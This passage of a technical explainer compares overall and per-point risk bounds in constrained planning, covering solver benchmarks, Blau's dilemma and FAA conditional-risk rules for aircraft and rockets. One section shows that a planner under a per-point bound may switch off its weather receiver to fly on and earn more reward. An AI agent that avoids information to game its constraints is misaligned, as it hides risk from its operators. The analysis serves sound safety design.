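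The best plan under the overall bound always saves after a win and takes all its extra risk after a loss, where squandering earns 50 per unit of risk. The per-branch limit moves 0.025 of prior risk to the winning branch, where squandering earns about 21 per unit. The loss of 0.72 is the risk moved times the difference in earnings per unit, or $0.025 \times (50 - 21) \approx 0.72$.

(In this case the limit makes the winning branch *riskier*, raising its execution risk from 0.05 to 0.3. A per-point bound caps the risk in each branch, and an agent that maximises reward will use whatever room the cap leaves.)

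Levelling tends to lower the expected reward only slightly when the dangerous branch is rare. In the earlier example, the rich branch has reward $30\sqrt{r}$, the poor one has reward $10\sqrt{r}$, and the overall bound is 5%. If the rich branch has probability 0.01, the best plan runs a 42% risk there. Limiting both branches to 5% lowers the expected reward by about 2%, from 2.32 to 2.28. If the branches are equally likely, the best plan runs risks of 9% and 1%, and the same limit lowers the expected reward by about 11%. So the limit reduces reward least in rare branches, which are also the ones that an overall bound restricts least.

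Ayton and Williams measured the loss of reward in a larger problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among three gambling machines with uncertain payouts. Each play has a 0.05% to 0.15% chance of breaking the machine and ending the game. They used exhaustive search to find the best deterministic policy under the overall bound and the best policy that passes Vulcan's check. In games of two to eight plays, the policy that passes the check earned between 0% and 3.3% less reward. When they varied the strictness of the bound in games of four plays, the loss averaged 4.45% in the cases where there was one, and rose above 6% in a few narrow ranges of the bound.

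Because both searches were exhaustive, these losses come entirely from the check. Sampling added very little to them. In games of nine plays, the exhaustive search took about 18 minutes, while a minute of sampling came within 0.08% of its reward on average. In games of ten plays, RAO\* took 3,516 seconds to find the optimal policy. Vulcan took 310 seconds to return complete policies reliably, and these earned 1.2% less on average. RAO\* was faster in short games.

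These losses are small, but they would probably be larger in other problems. In this game, the agent knows each machine's chance of breaking from the start, and playing reveals only how well the machines pay. The agent never receives news like a bad weather report, which suddenly makes one branch much more dangerous than another.

### What Ho and colleagues measured

In Ho and colleagues' experiments, the danger does depend on what the agent learns. They tested ARCS on four kinds of problem:

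- the simplified cave, as a counter-example to ordinary planning;
- Tunnels, a larger cave with three tunnels, in which the tunnel with the highest reward is also the most likely to be rocky;
- a constrained version of Tiger, in which an agent pays to listen at two doors before opening one;
- a constrained version of RockSample, in which a rover on a grid decides which rocks to examine and collect.

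The main comparison is with CGCP, which finds near-optimal policies for an expected-cost limit that applies only at the start. Ho and colleagues also ran a version that replans at every step with the updated belief and remaining limit. They gave each solver 300 seconds to compute a policy and simulated that policy 1,000 times. The replanning version instead had 300 seconds for every action and was simulated 100 times.

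The violation rate is the fraction of runs in which the remaining limit $d$ becomes negative, meaning that the agent has knowingly accepted more expected cost than the original limit allows. It doesn't measure how often anything goes wrong. If a rover enters a tunnel that is probably rocky, the run counts as a violation even if the rover finds no rocks, while a run in which it hits rocks after a string of good readings may not count. ARCS searches for policies that keep $d$ from becoming negative, so its violation rates of zero show that the search succeeded but aren't independent evidence of safety.

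| Problem | CGCP: reward, violation rate | CGCP replanned: reward, violation rate | ARCS: reward, violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-example | 12.00, 0.51 | 6.12, 0.00 | 10.00, 0 |
| Tunnels | 1.61, 0.50 | 1.22, 0.31 | 1.03, 0 |
| RockSample, 4×4 grid, 4 rocks | 10.43, 0.51 | 1.68, 0.78 | 6.52, 0 |
| RockSample, 5×5 grid, 7 rocks | 11.98, 0.41 | 9.64, 0.18 | 11.77, 0 |
| RockSample, 7×7 grid, 8 rocks | 10.78, 0.36 | 11.17, 0.20 | 6.61, 0 |
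| Tiger | −1.69, 0.75 | −2.98, 0.14 | −5.75, 0 |

Outside Tiger, CGCP violated the rule in 36% to 51% of runs, although its average costs were close to or below the limit. In Tunnels, it entered the most dangerous tunnel about half the time even after observing rocks there. Ho and colleagues conclude that knowingly exceeding the limit is a common result of applying the constraint only at the start. These figures support that conclusion, at least for problems of this kind.

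A low violation rate means little unless the reward is reported too. CPBVI, an older solver in the same tests, never broke the rule on the two larger RockSample grids, but it also earned no reward there.

Replanning lowered CGCP's reward in every problem except the 7×7 grid. The apparent gain there was 0.39, which could easily be noise because the replanner's average has a standard error of 1.53. Replanning also reduced the violation rate in most problems but raised it from 0.51 to 0.78 on the 4×4 grid.

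A planner that updates its remaining limit can still break the rule. One reason is that CGCP's new plan is randomised, so it keeps the limit on average over the random draw, but the action it draws may exceed the limit. Another is that each new plan restricts only the average over future observations, so an unfavourable observation may leave the agent with no permitted continuation. ARCS would have avoided that position in advance.

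### Separating the rule from the search

The difference in reward between CGCP and ARCS includes both the reward that the rule forbids and the reward that ARCS fails to find in 300 seconds. To measure the second part, Ho and colleagues compared the rewards that each solver could guarantee with the cost limit raised to 1,000, which was too high to restrict anything, so any shortfall came from the search.

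ARCS matched SARSOP, a standard solver for problems without constraints, on the counter-example, Tunnels and the 4×4 grid. On Tiger, ARCS guaranteed −1.4, while SARSOP guaranteed 1.93. On the 5×5 grid, ARCS reached 14.9 and SARSOP reached 23.9. After 1,000 seconds, ARCS had improved only to 15.3, compared with 24.0 for SARSOP.

ARCS falls behind because it treats the same belief with two different remaining limits as two separate nodes, so what it computes at one doesn't help at the other. SARSOP and CGCP can apply an improvement at one belief to many others. This sharing is especially useful in Tiger, where the agent keeps returning to the same few beliefs.

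The unlimited test helps to interpret the losses in the main comparison:

- **Counter-example.** The loss of 2.00, or 17%, is entirely the price of the rule, since the best policy that keeps the rule earns 10.
- **Tunnels and the 4×4 grid.** The losses of 36% and 37% are probably mostly due to the rule, because the search does well here without a limit. In Tunnels, ARCS used only 0.44 of its permitted cost of 1, much as the survey aircraft leaves half of its bound unused.
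- **The 5×5 grid.** ARCS earned only 2% less than CGCP, but this says little about the price of the rule. In the unlimited test, both solvers were far from the best reward after 300 seconds.
- **The 7×7 grid.** The loss of 39% can't be divided, because Ho and colleagues didn't run the unlimited test on this grid. Judging by the smaller 5×5 grid, incomplete search probably accounts for much of it.

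On an even larger RockSample problem, with an 11×11 grid, ARCS and CGCP both sent the rover straight to the exit without examining any rocks. With a faster search, the rule might reduce performance less than these tests suggest, or more, since CGCP would also improve.

### Newer algorithms and learned policies

Gan and Mandal use a different method for problems in which the agent can see its state. For each state, their algorithm approximates the set of all pairs of expected reward and expected cost that a policy could achieve while keeping the rule from that state on. During the run, the agent holds one such pair as a target. It finds action probabilities, and a new target for each possible next state, that together average out to the current target. It then acts and adopts the target for the state it reaches. The target replaces the whole history, much as a carried allowance does.

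They prove that this takes polynomial time and gives a reward within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, while exceeding each limit by at most $\delta$. An operator could allow for the excess by setting each limit $\delta$ lower. But if the policy may depend only on the current state, finding even an approximately optimal one is NP-hard. Allowing the agent a memory therefore makes planning easier as well as raising the reward. The costs in their model are discounted, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to a failure probability.

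A learning algorithm's risk estimates also change as its policy changes, which is why a learner can keep switching policies in the two-cell example. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require an action to meet the limit over the next step, the next two steps, and so on up to some horizon. An action that fails at one horizon can't qualify at a longer one, so the set of permitted actions can only shrink, and it eventually stops changing.

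They tested this on a grid beside a cliff, where the agent moves as intended half the time and in a random direction otherwise. For limits around 0.8, ordinary value iteration was still switching between policies after 50 rounds and classified some unsafe policies as safe. The new method settled within 15 rounds and stayed within the limit throughout. It requires a model of the environment, and its approximations may rule out some safe actions.

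Some recent work on reinforcement learning limits risk at every time step but not after every history. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the requirement that the agent survive to each time $t$ with probability at least $1-\delta_t$. These probabilities are computed from the start, so the agent can still run a high risk in a rare branch. The paper shows that the requirement implies a single condition on survival to a random time, which fits discounted learning better. But the single condition is much weaker than the requirement. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that is certain to fail at step 300 survives to the random time with probability $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%.

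Changing the objective can also prevent some deliberate failures, without any per-point bound. Schmid and colleagues give an example with two actions. One costs nothing and always fails, while the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required success probability is 25%, the policy with the lowest expected cost chooses each action with probability 1/2 and succeeds in 25% of runs. Successful runs cost 1 under this policy, just as they do if the second action is always chosen, so randomizing lowers the cost only of failed runs. Their objective ignores that cost, so always choosing the second action is also optimal, and it succeeds in 50% of runs.

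## Choosing between one bound for the whole run and a bound at every point

An action can satisfy either an overall bound or a per-point bound while breaking the other. On the survey flight with a limit of 0.04, flying on in bad weather at a risk of 0.12 satisfies the overall bound but breaks a per-point bound. The choice of bound depends on what the operator meant by 0.04, so we can't settle it mathematically.

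One way to learn which bound an operator wants is to ask, before launch, what risk they would accept if the weather turned bad. An operator who says "up to 0.13, since the other flights are so safe" wants an overall bound, and one who says "still 0.04" wants a per-point bound. Carpentier and colleagues question whether the same limit should apply in every later problem, since people's view of the constraint may change as the run goes on.

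### The case for an overall bound

Requirements often limit the total number of failures. A company that can tolerate losing at most 5 vehicles in every 100 may not care which 5 it loses. A per-point bound expresses such a requirement poorly. Heck and colleagues proved that a shield that evaluates each history in isolation can guarantee the total bound only by interfering with some policies that already meet it.

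An overall bound also lets the planner take risk where it adds most to the expected reward. In the lottery with randomisation, a limit of 0.3 in each branch lowers the expected reward by about 4%, yet 30% of runs end in bankruptcy with or without it. The per-point limit therefore has no benefit for someone who cares only about the total risk.

This argument is strongest when the same party gains and loses in every branch. Suppose a delivery robot takes more risk in the streets where hurrying saves the most time. Its overall failure probability may stay at 5%, but the residents of those streets bear most of the risk, while someone else benefits from the time saved.

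A high-risk branch also isn't a fault in itself if the operator meant to limit average risk. Ho and colleagues want to rule out the plan that sends the rover into tunnel A after a bad reading, but they still call its behaviour "mathematically correct" because the plan satisfies its constraint. Even the safest policy passes through some high-risk points, so a plan shouldn't be faulted for risk it can't avoid. Taking avoidable risk is defensible only if the operator did want to limit the average.

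### The case for a bound at every point

After a crash in bad weather, an investigator will ask why the aircraft continued at a risk of 0.12 when it could have turned back at a risk of 0.03. The operator could reply that most of its flights meet clear weather. That explains how the policy passed its audit, but it doesn't justify continuing this flight, because the low risk of the other flights didn't make this one safer.

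The operator could reply that everyone who bore the risk had accepted the whole policy beforehand and expected to gain from it. That seems a fair answer if the aircraft carries no one and belongs to the company that chose the policy. It is weaker for passengers who never saw the policy, and it doesn't work at all for people on the ground.

Commitment also matters because, as in the cave, a plan that relies on taking a large risk in a bad branch is worth its expected reward only if the agent actually takes that risk. Carpentier and colleagues think it more reasonable in practice to use all the available information when posing the problem again. Software can commit more firmly than a person because it can store an allowance and follow it. But if a supervisor can call the vehicle back, the supervisor's likely decision is also part of the policy, and the operator should include it when computing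 the reward.

Per-point bounds are also easier for a separate monitor to enforce. Axelrod and colleagues note that their safety certificates take little computing power to verify, so a monitor could check that the robot is keeping its "safety contract". The monitor needs the robot's history and current plan, but not plans for branches the robot never entered.

### When a branch is more likely than the model assumes

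Another argument for per-point bounds is that model errors do the most harm in rare branches, where an overall bound allows the most risk. A small calculation shows that this is only partly right.

Suppose the run starts with a chance event, before anything can fail. The model gives one branch a probability of $p$, but the true probability is $3p$. The model is right about the risk inside each branch. Under an overall bound of 5%, let the planner put as much risk as it can into this branch and use whatever remains of the bound elsewhere. With $p$ at 1%, failure can be certain in the branch, which uses 1 percentage point of the bound and leaves a risk of $0.04/0.99$, or 4.04%, for the other runs. The true overall risk is then

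$$0.03 \times 1 + 0.97 \times 0.0404 = 0.069.$$

The table repeats the calculation for other values of $p$. The last two columns add a cap on the risk in any single branch, first at 10% and then at 5%.

| Assumed probability of the branch | Planned risk in the branch, no cap | True overall risk, no cap | True overall risk, 10% cap | True overall risk, 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 5% |
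| 1% | 100% | 6.9% | 5.1% | 5% |
| 5% | 100% | 15% | 5.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 15% | 7.5% | 5% |

For a single very rare branch, the error hardly changes the overall risk. It raises the risk most when the branch is likely enough to use the whole bound, and the true risk is then three times the bound. That is the maximum, because the overall risk is at most $k\Delta$ if no history is more than $k$ times as likely as the model predicts.

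Rare branches are still a concern for two reasons. First, their probabilities are easy to misjudge by a factor of three. A branch with a true probability of 3% turns up at most once in 100 runs about one time in five, so an operator could easily put it at 1%. An operator would almost never mistake a 30% branch for a 10% one on the same evidence. Second, errors can share a cause. Fifty kinds of storm at 0.1% each add up to 5%, and if the model underestimates all of them threefold, the effect is the same as underestimating a single 5% branch threefold.

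With a 5% cap at every point, errors in the branch probabilities can't push the overall risk above 5%, because the overall risk is a weighted average of the branch risks. The cap doesn't protect against errors in the estimated risk within a branch, and the operator probably has the least data about the rarest branches. If the true risk in a branch with a 1% probability is 15% instead of 5%, the overall risk rises only to 5.1%, but an agent in that branch faces three times the risk that its operator approved.

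### Blau's dilemma

In 1974 R. A. Blau described how free information can appear harmful under a chance constraint. Ordinarily this can't happen, because a decision maker can always ignore what they learn.

Suppose a vehicle needs a reserve battery for a mission. In 96% of missions it needs 2 units of reserve, but in the other 4% there is a storm and it needs 10. The operator wants to carry as little reserve as possible while keeping the failure probability within 5%. Without a forecast, the operator would carry 2 units, and the vehicle would fail only in storms, so the failure probability would be 4%.

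Now give the operator a perfect forecast at no charge, and apply the 5% limit after it arrives. When the forecast is calm, 2 units are enough. When it predicts a storm, 2 units mean certain failure, so the vehicle has to carry 10. The average load is

$$0.96 \times 2 + 0.04 \times 10 = 2.32,$$

which is more than before. Judged by the load alone, the operator would do better to refuse the forecast.

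Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming in the 1950s, replied to Blau in 1975, and Irving LaValle resumed the debate in the 1980s. The outcome in the battery example depends on which probability the constraint limits.

If the bound limits the average risk, the forecast can't do any harm, because the operator may ignore it and carry 2 units every time. It can even help. Since 2 units are useless in a storm, the planner can leave them behind whenever the forecast predicts one. This lowers the average load to 1.92 and keeps the risk at 4%, but the vehicle then sets out into every storm with no reserve, which many operators would dislike.

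If the constraint limits the conditional probability, the forecast adds 0.32 units to the average load but cuts the failure rate from 4% to zero. This looks like harm only because the objective doesn't count safety beyond the limit. An operator who would gladly carry another 0.32 units to save four vehicles in a hundred is better off with the forecast. A per-point bound can therefore be reasonable even though it gives information a negative value as measured by that objective.

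A bound at every point has a troubling practical consequence: it can give an agent a reason to avoid gathering information. Suppose the survey aircraft can switch off its weather receiver, and the limit is 0.04 at every decision point. With the receiver on, the aircraft has to turn back in bad weather and completes 1.78 legs on average. With it off, the aircraft has no weather information, and its execution risk from flying on after the first leg is 0.028. This is within the limit, so it always flies on and completes 1.95 legs on average. A planner that maximises completed legs will therefore switch the receiver off, which raises the prior risk from 0.0199 to 0.0377 even though the policy keeps to the limit at every point. Subtracting the risk already taken doesn't help, because the remaining limit after the first leg is 0.03, which still allows the aircraft to fly on.

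An operator using a per-point bound should require the agent to use any sensor it can use without penalty, and check whether the policy avoids readings that an unconstrained policy would take. Under an overall bound, the aircraft has no such reason to switch off its receiver, because it can complete 1.95 legs with the receiver on.

### Conditional limits on aircraft failures

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits both average risk and conditional risk for large aircraft and for rockets.

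The aircraft rule, published in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), deals with latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur. For example, a backup valve might be stuck for months without effect until the main valve also fails. The FAA says it made the rule in response to accidents and incidents, some of which happened partly because design standards did too little to control latent failures. The old regulations also allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft in which one latent failure plus one other failure could be catastrophic.

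The limit on average risk requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the accompanying guidance, puts at $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. No single failure may cause a catastrophe either. If two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay latent for more than one flight, the manufacturer also has to show that:

- adding further fault tolerance is impractical;
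- once any single latent failure is present, the remaining probability of catastrophe is "remote", meaning that it may happen several times over the life of a fleet but not to every aircraft;
- the latent failures that could combine with each active failure have a total probability of at most 1/1000.

Let $L$ be the probability that the latent failure is present and $r$ the hourly rate of the second failure. The average limit requires $L \times r \le 10^{-9}$. In the guidance's two examples, $r$ has to be about $10^{-6}$ if $L$ is $10^{-3}$, and $L$ can be at most $10^{-4}$ if $r$ is $10^{-5}$. Without the conditional limit, a design with $L = 10^{-6}$ and $r = 10^{-3}$ would also pass. An aircraft with the latent failure would have one chance in a thousand of catastrophe in every hour of flight. The survey aircraft follows the same pattern when it flies in very rare weather that makes its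 loss certain.

The rule conditions on the state of the backup valve, which the crew doesn't know. A per-point bound based on the crew's belief would not help, because the crew would average over the valve's possible states and calculate a risk of only $10^{-9}$. An operator who worries about hidden faults may therefore need to limit the risk given each fault, as well as the risk given each history.

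For jammed flight controls, the FAA sets a conditional limit but no overall one. It excluded jams from the overall calculation because estimating the probability of a jam isn't practical. Instead, the manufacturer must show that the aircraft can keep flying and land after a jam, and that the combined probability of further failures that would prevent this is at most 1/1000.

The FAA first proposed a 1/1000 limit on every significant latent failure that a manufacturer couldn't practically eliminate. Garmin, an avionics manufacturer, objected that the limit would apply no matter how many other failures it would take to cause a catastrophe, and the FAA moved the limit into guidance. The guidance allows for cases where meeting the limit would require complicated maintenance on the flight line, which could itself introduce errors.

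### Conditional limits on rocket launches

For rockets, the main quantity is the expected number of casualties, where a casualty is a person who is seriously injured or killed. According to the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, an operator may launch only if:

- the expected number of casualties among the public is at most $10^{-4}$ per launch;
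- the probability of becoming a casualty is at most $10^{-6}$ for any individual member of the public.

The operator also has to protect the public against high-consequence events in areas it does not control. It can do this by showing that no reasonably foreseeable failure, in any significant period of flight, would cause more than $10^{-3}$ expected casualties *given that the failure happens*. Alternatively, it can use a system that can abort the flight, or show a sufficient record of reliability.

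The conditional figure is the expected number of casualties from an event divided by the probability of the event. Suppose an engine failure has a probability of 1/1000 and would cause 0.05 casualties on average. It contributes $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to the launch's total expected casualties, which is half the rule's limit for the whole launch. But its conditional figure is 0.05, or 50 times the conditional limit. Because that figure is above $10^{-2}$, an operator who relies on flight abort would have to meet the stricter of two standards for the abort system.

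A launch can also meet the conditional limit and still exceed the average one. Wilde (2019), in *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort*, gives a failure probability near 0.3 for the first launches of new rockets from experienced manufacturers. If each failure would cause exactly $10^{-3}$ casualties on average, the launch's expected casualties would be $3 \times 10^{-4}$, three times the average limit.

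The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), which explains how to comply, says that the conditional measure does not depend on the vehicle's failure probability. Wilde, an FAA engineer, explains that the draft rule avoids this dependence because failure probability is typically the largest source of uncertainty in estimates of public risk. He adds that the conditional limit protects the public from unlikely but catastrophic events. An earlier rule for unproven reusable rockets took the same approach, limiting expected casualties to $10^{-4}$ on the assumption that the vehicle would fail.

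The guidance addresses two ways in which averaging could hide a dangerous branch. An operator can't ignore a failure just because it is improbable, since "reasonably foreseeable" covers whatever a methodical assessment of the system would identify. The operator should also compute the conditional figure for intervals of one second or less. Suppose a rocket is equally likely to fail in each second of a certain minute, and a failure would cause an expected 0.06 casualties in one of those seconds and none in the others. Averaged over the minute, the figure is 0.001, which just meets the limit, but in the dangerous second it is 60 times the limit.

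Airliners show why the rule accepts reliability as an alternative. According to Wilde, US airlines had about three accidents per ten million departures between 1984 and 2013, with an average of 0.9 deaths on the ground per accident. Those deaths per accident are about 900 times the conditional limit for rockets, yet the average risk is only $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per departure. A limit that ignores the failure probability is much less necessary when millions of departures have established that probability.

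The conditional limit is also the more flexible of the two. Operators may propose an equivalent alternative to it, which they can't do for most other criteria in the same section, according to the FAA's slides *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021). Combining a firm overall bound with a more flexible conditional limit seems sensible for robots too.

### A procedure for choosing

The answers to five questions narrow the choice. "Either" in the table means that the answer does not favour one kind of bound.

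| Question | Answer | Bound that fits | Check to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk? | A fleet, or an owner who repeats the run many times | Overall | Prior risk, recomputed with the probability of each dangerous branch tripled |
| | One identifiable party | Per-point, usually with an overall bound | Largest avoidable risk at any reachable decision point |
| Will the agent replan? | No | Either | Whether any person or program can override the plan |
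| | Yes | Overall with a carried allowance, or per-point with spent risk counted | Failure rate of the replanning agent itself, not of its first plan |
| Can the agent store its allowance reliably? | Yes | Overall with a carried allowance | Restart the agent mid-run and see whether the allowance survives |
| | No | Fixed limits on single steps that together keep within $\Delta$ | Maximum number of steps, and whether each step has a permitted action |
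| Does failure end the run? | Yes | Either | Whether the model really has no actions after a failure |
| | No | Overall bound on the first failure, plus a limit on later failures or total harm | What the policy does after a simulated first failure |
| Is a safe fallback always available? | Yes | Per-point without exceptions | Lowest achievable risk at every reachable point, against the limit |
| | No | Overall, plus a limit on avoidable risk | Prior risk with every exception included |

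An operator should test the fallback instead of assuming that it is safe. The launch rules require this for aborts, since the operator must set abort limits that avoid an abort when it would put the public at greater collective risk than continuing the flight.

The answers may point in different directions. A crewed aircraft might replan, for instance, and have no safe fallback in a storm. The question of who bears the risk should probably come first, because the other four are mostly about whether a bound will work as intended. If one party bears the risk and the agent can store an allowance, the operator can use both kinds of bound together:

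1. Set an overall bound $\Delta$ and a higher cap $c$ on the risk at any decision point.
2. Let the planner divide its allowance among branches as usual, but give no branch more than $c$, unless even the safest policy there has a higher risk. In that case, give the branch its lowest achievable risk.
3. Store the allowance during the run, and make every new plan keep to it and to the cap.

The allowances still average to at most $\Delta$, so the overall guarantee holds after replanning as long as the model is accurate. If the model's branch probabilities are wrong, the cap limits how high the true risk can go. In the earlier table, a 10% cap cuts the worst true risk from 15% to 7.5%.

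Setting $c$ to 1 leaves only the overall bound, while setting it to $\Delta$ gives the same limit everywhere. To choose a value in between, the operator can compute the best policy for each of several caps and compare the results. On the survey flight with $\Delta$ at 0.04, any cap from 0.04 to just below 0.12 makes the aircraft turn back in bad weather, and it completes 1.78 legs on average. With a cap of 0.12 or above, it flies on and completes 1.95 on average. The operator has to decide whether an extra 0.17 legs per flight is worth quadrupling the risk, from 0.03 to 0.12, on the one flight in five that meets bad weather.
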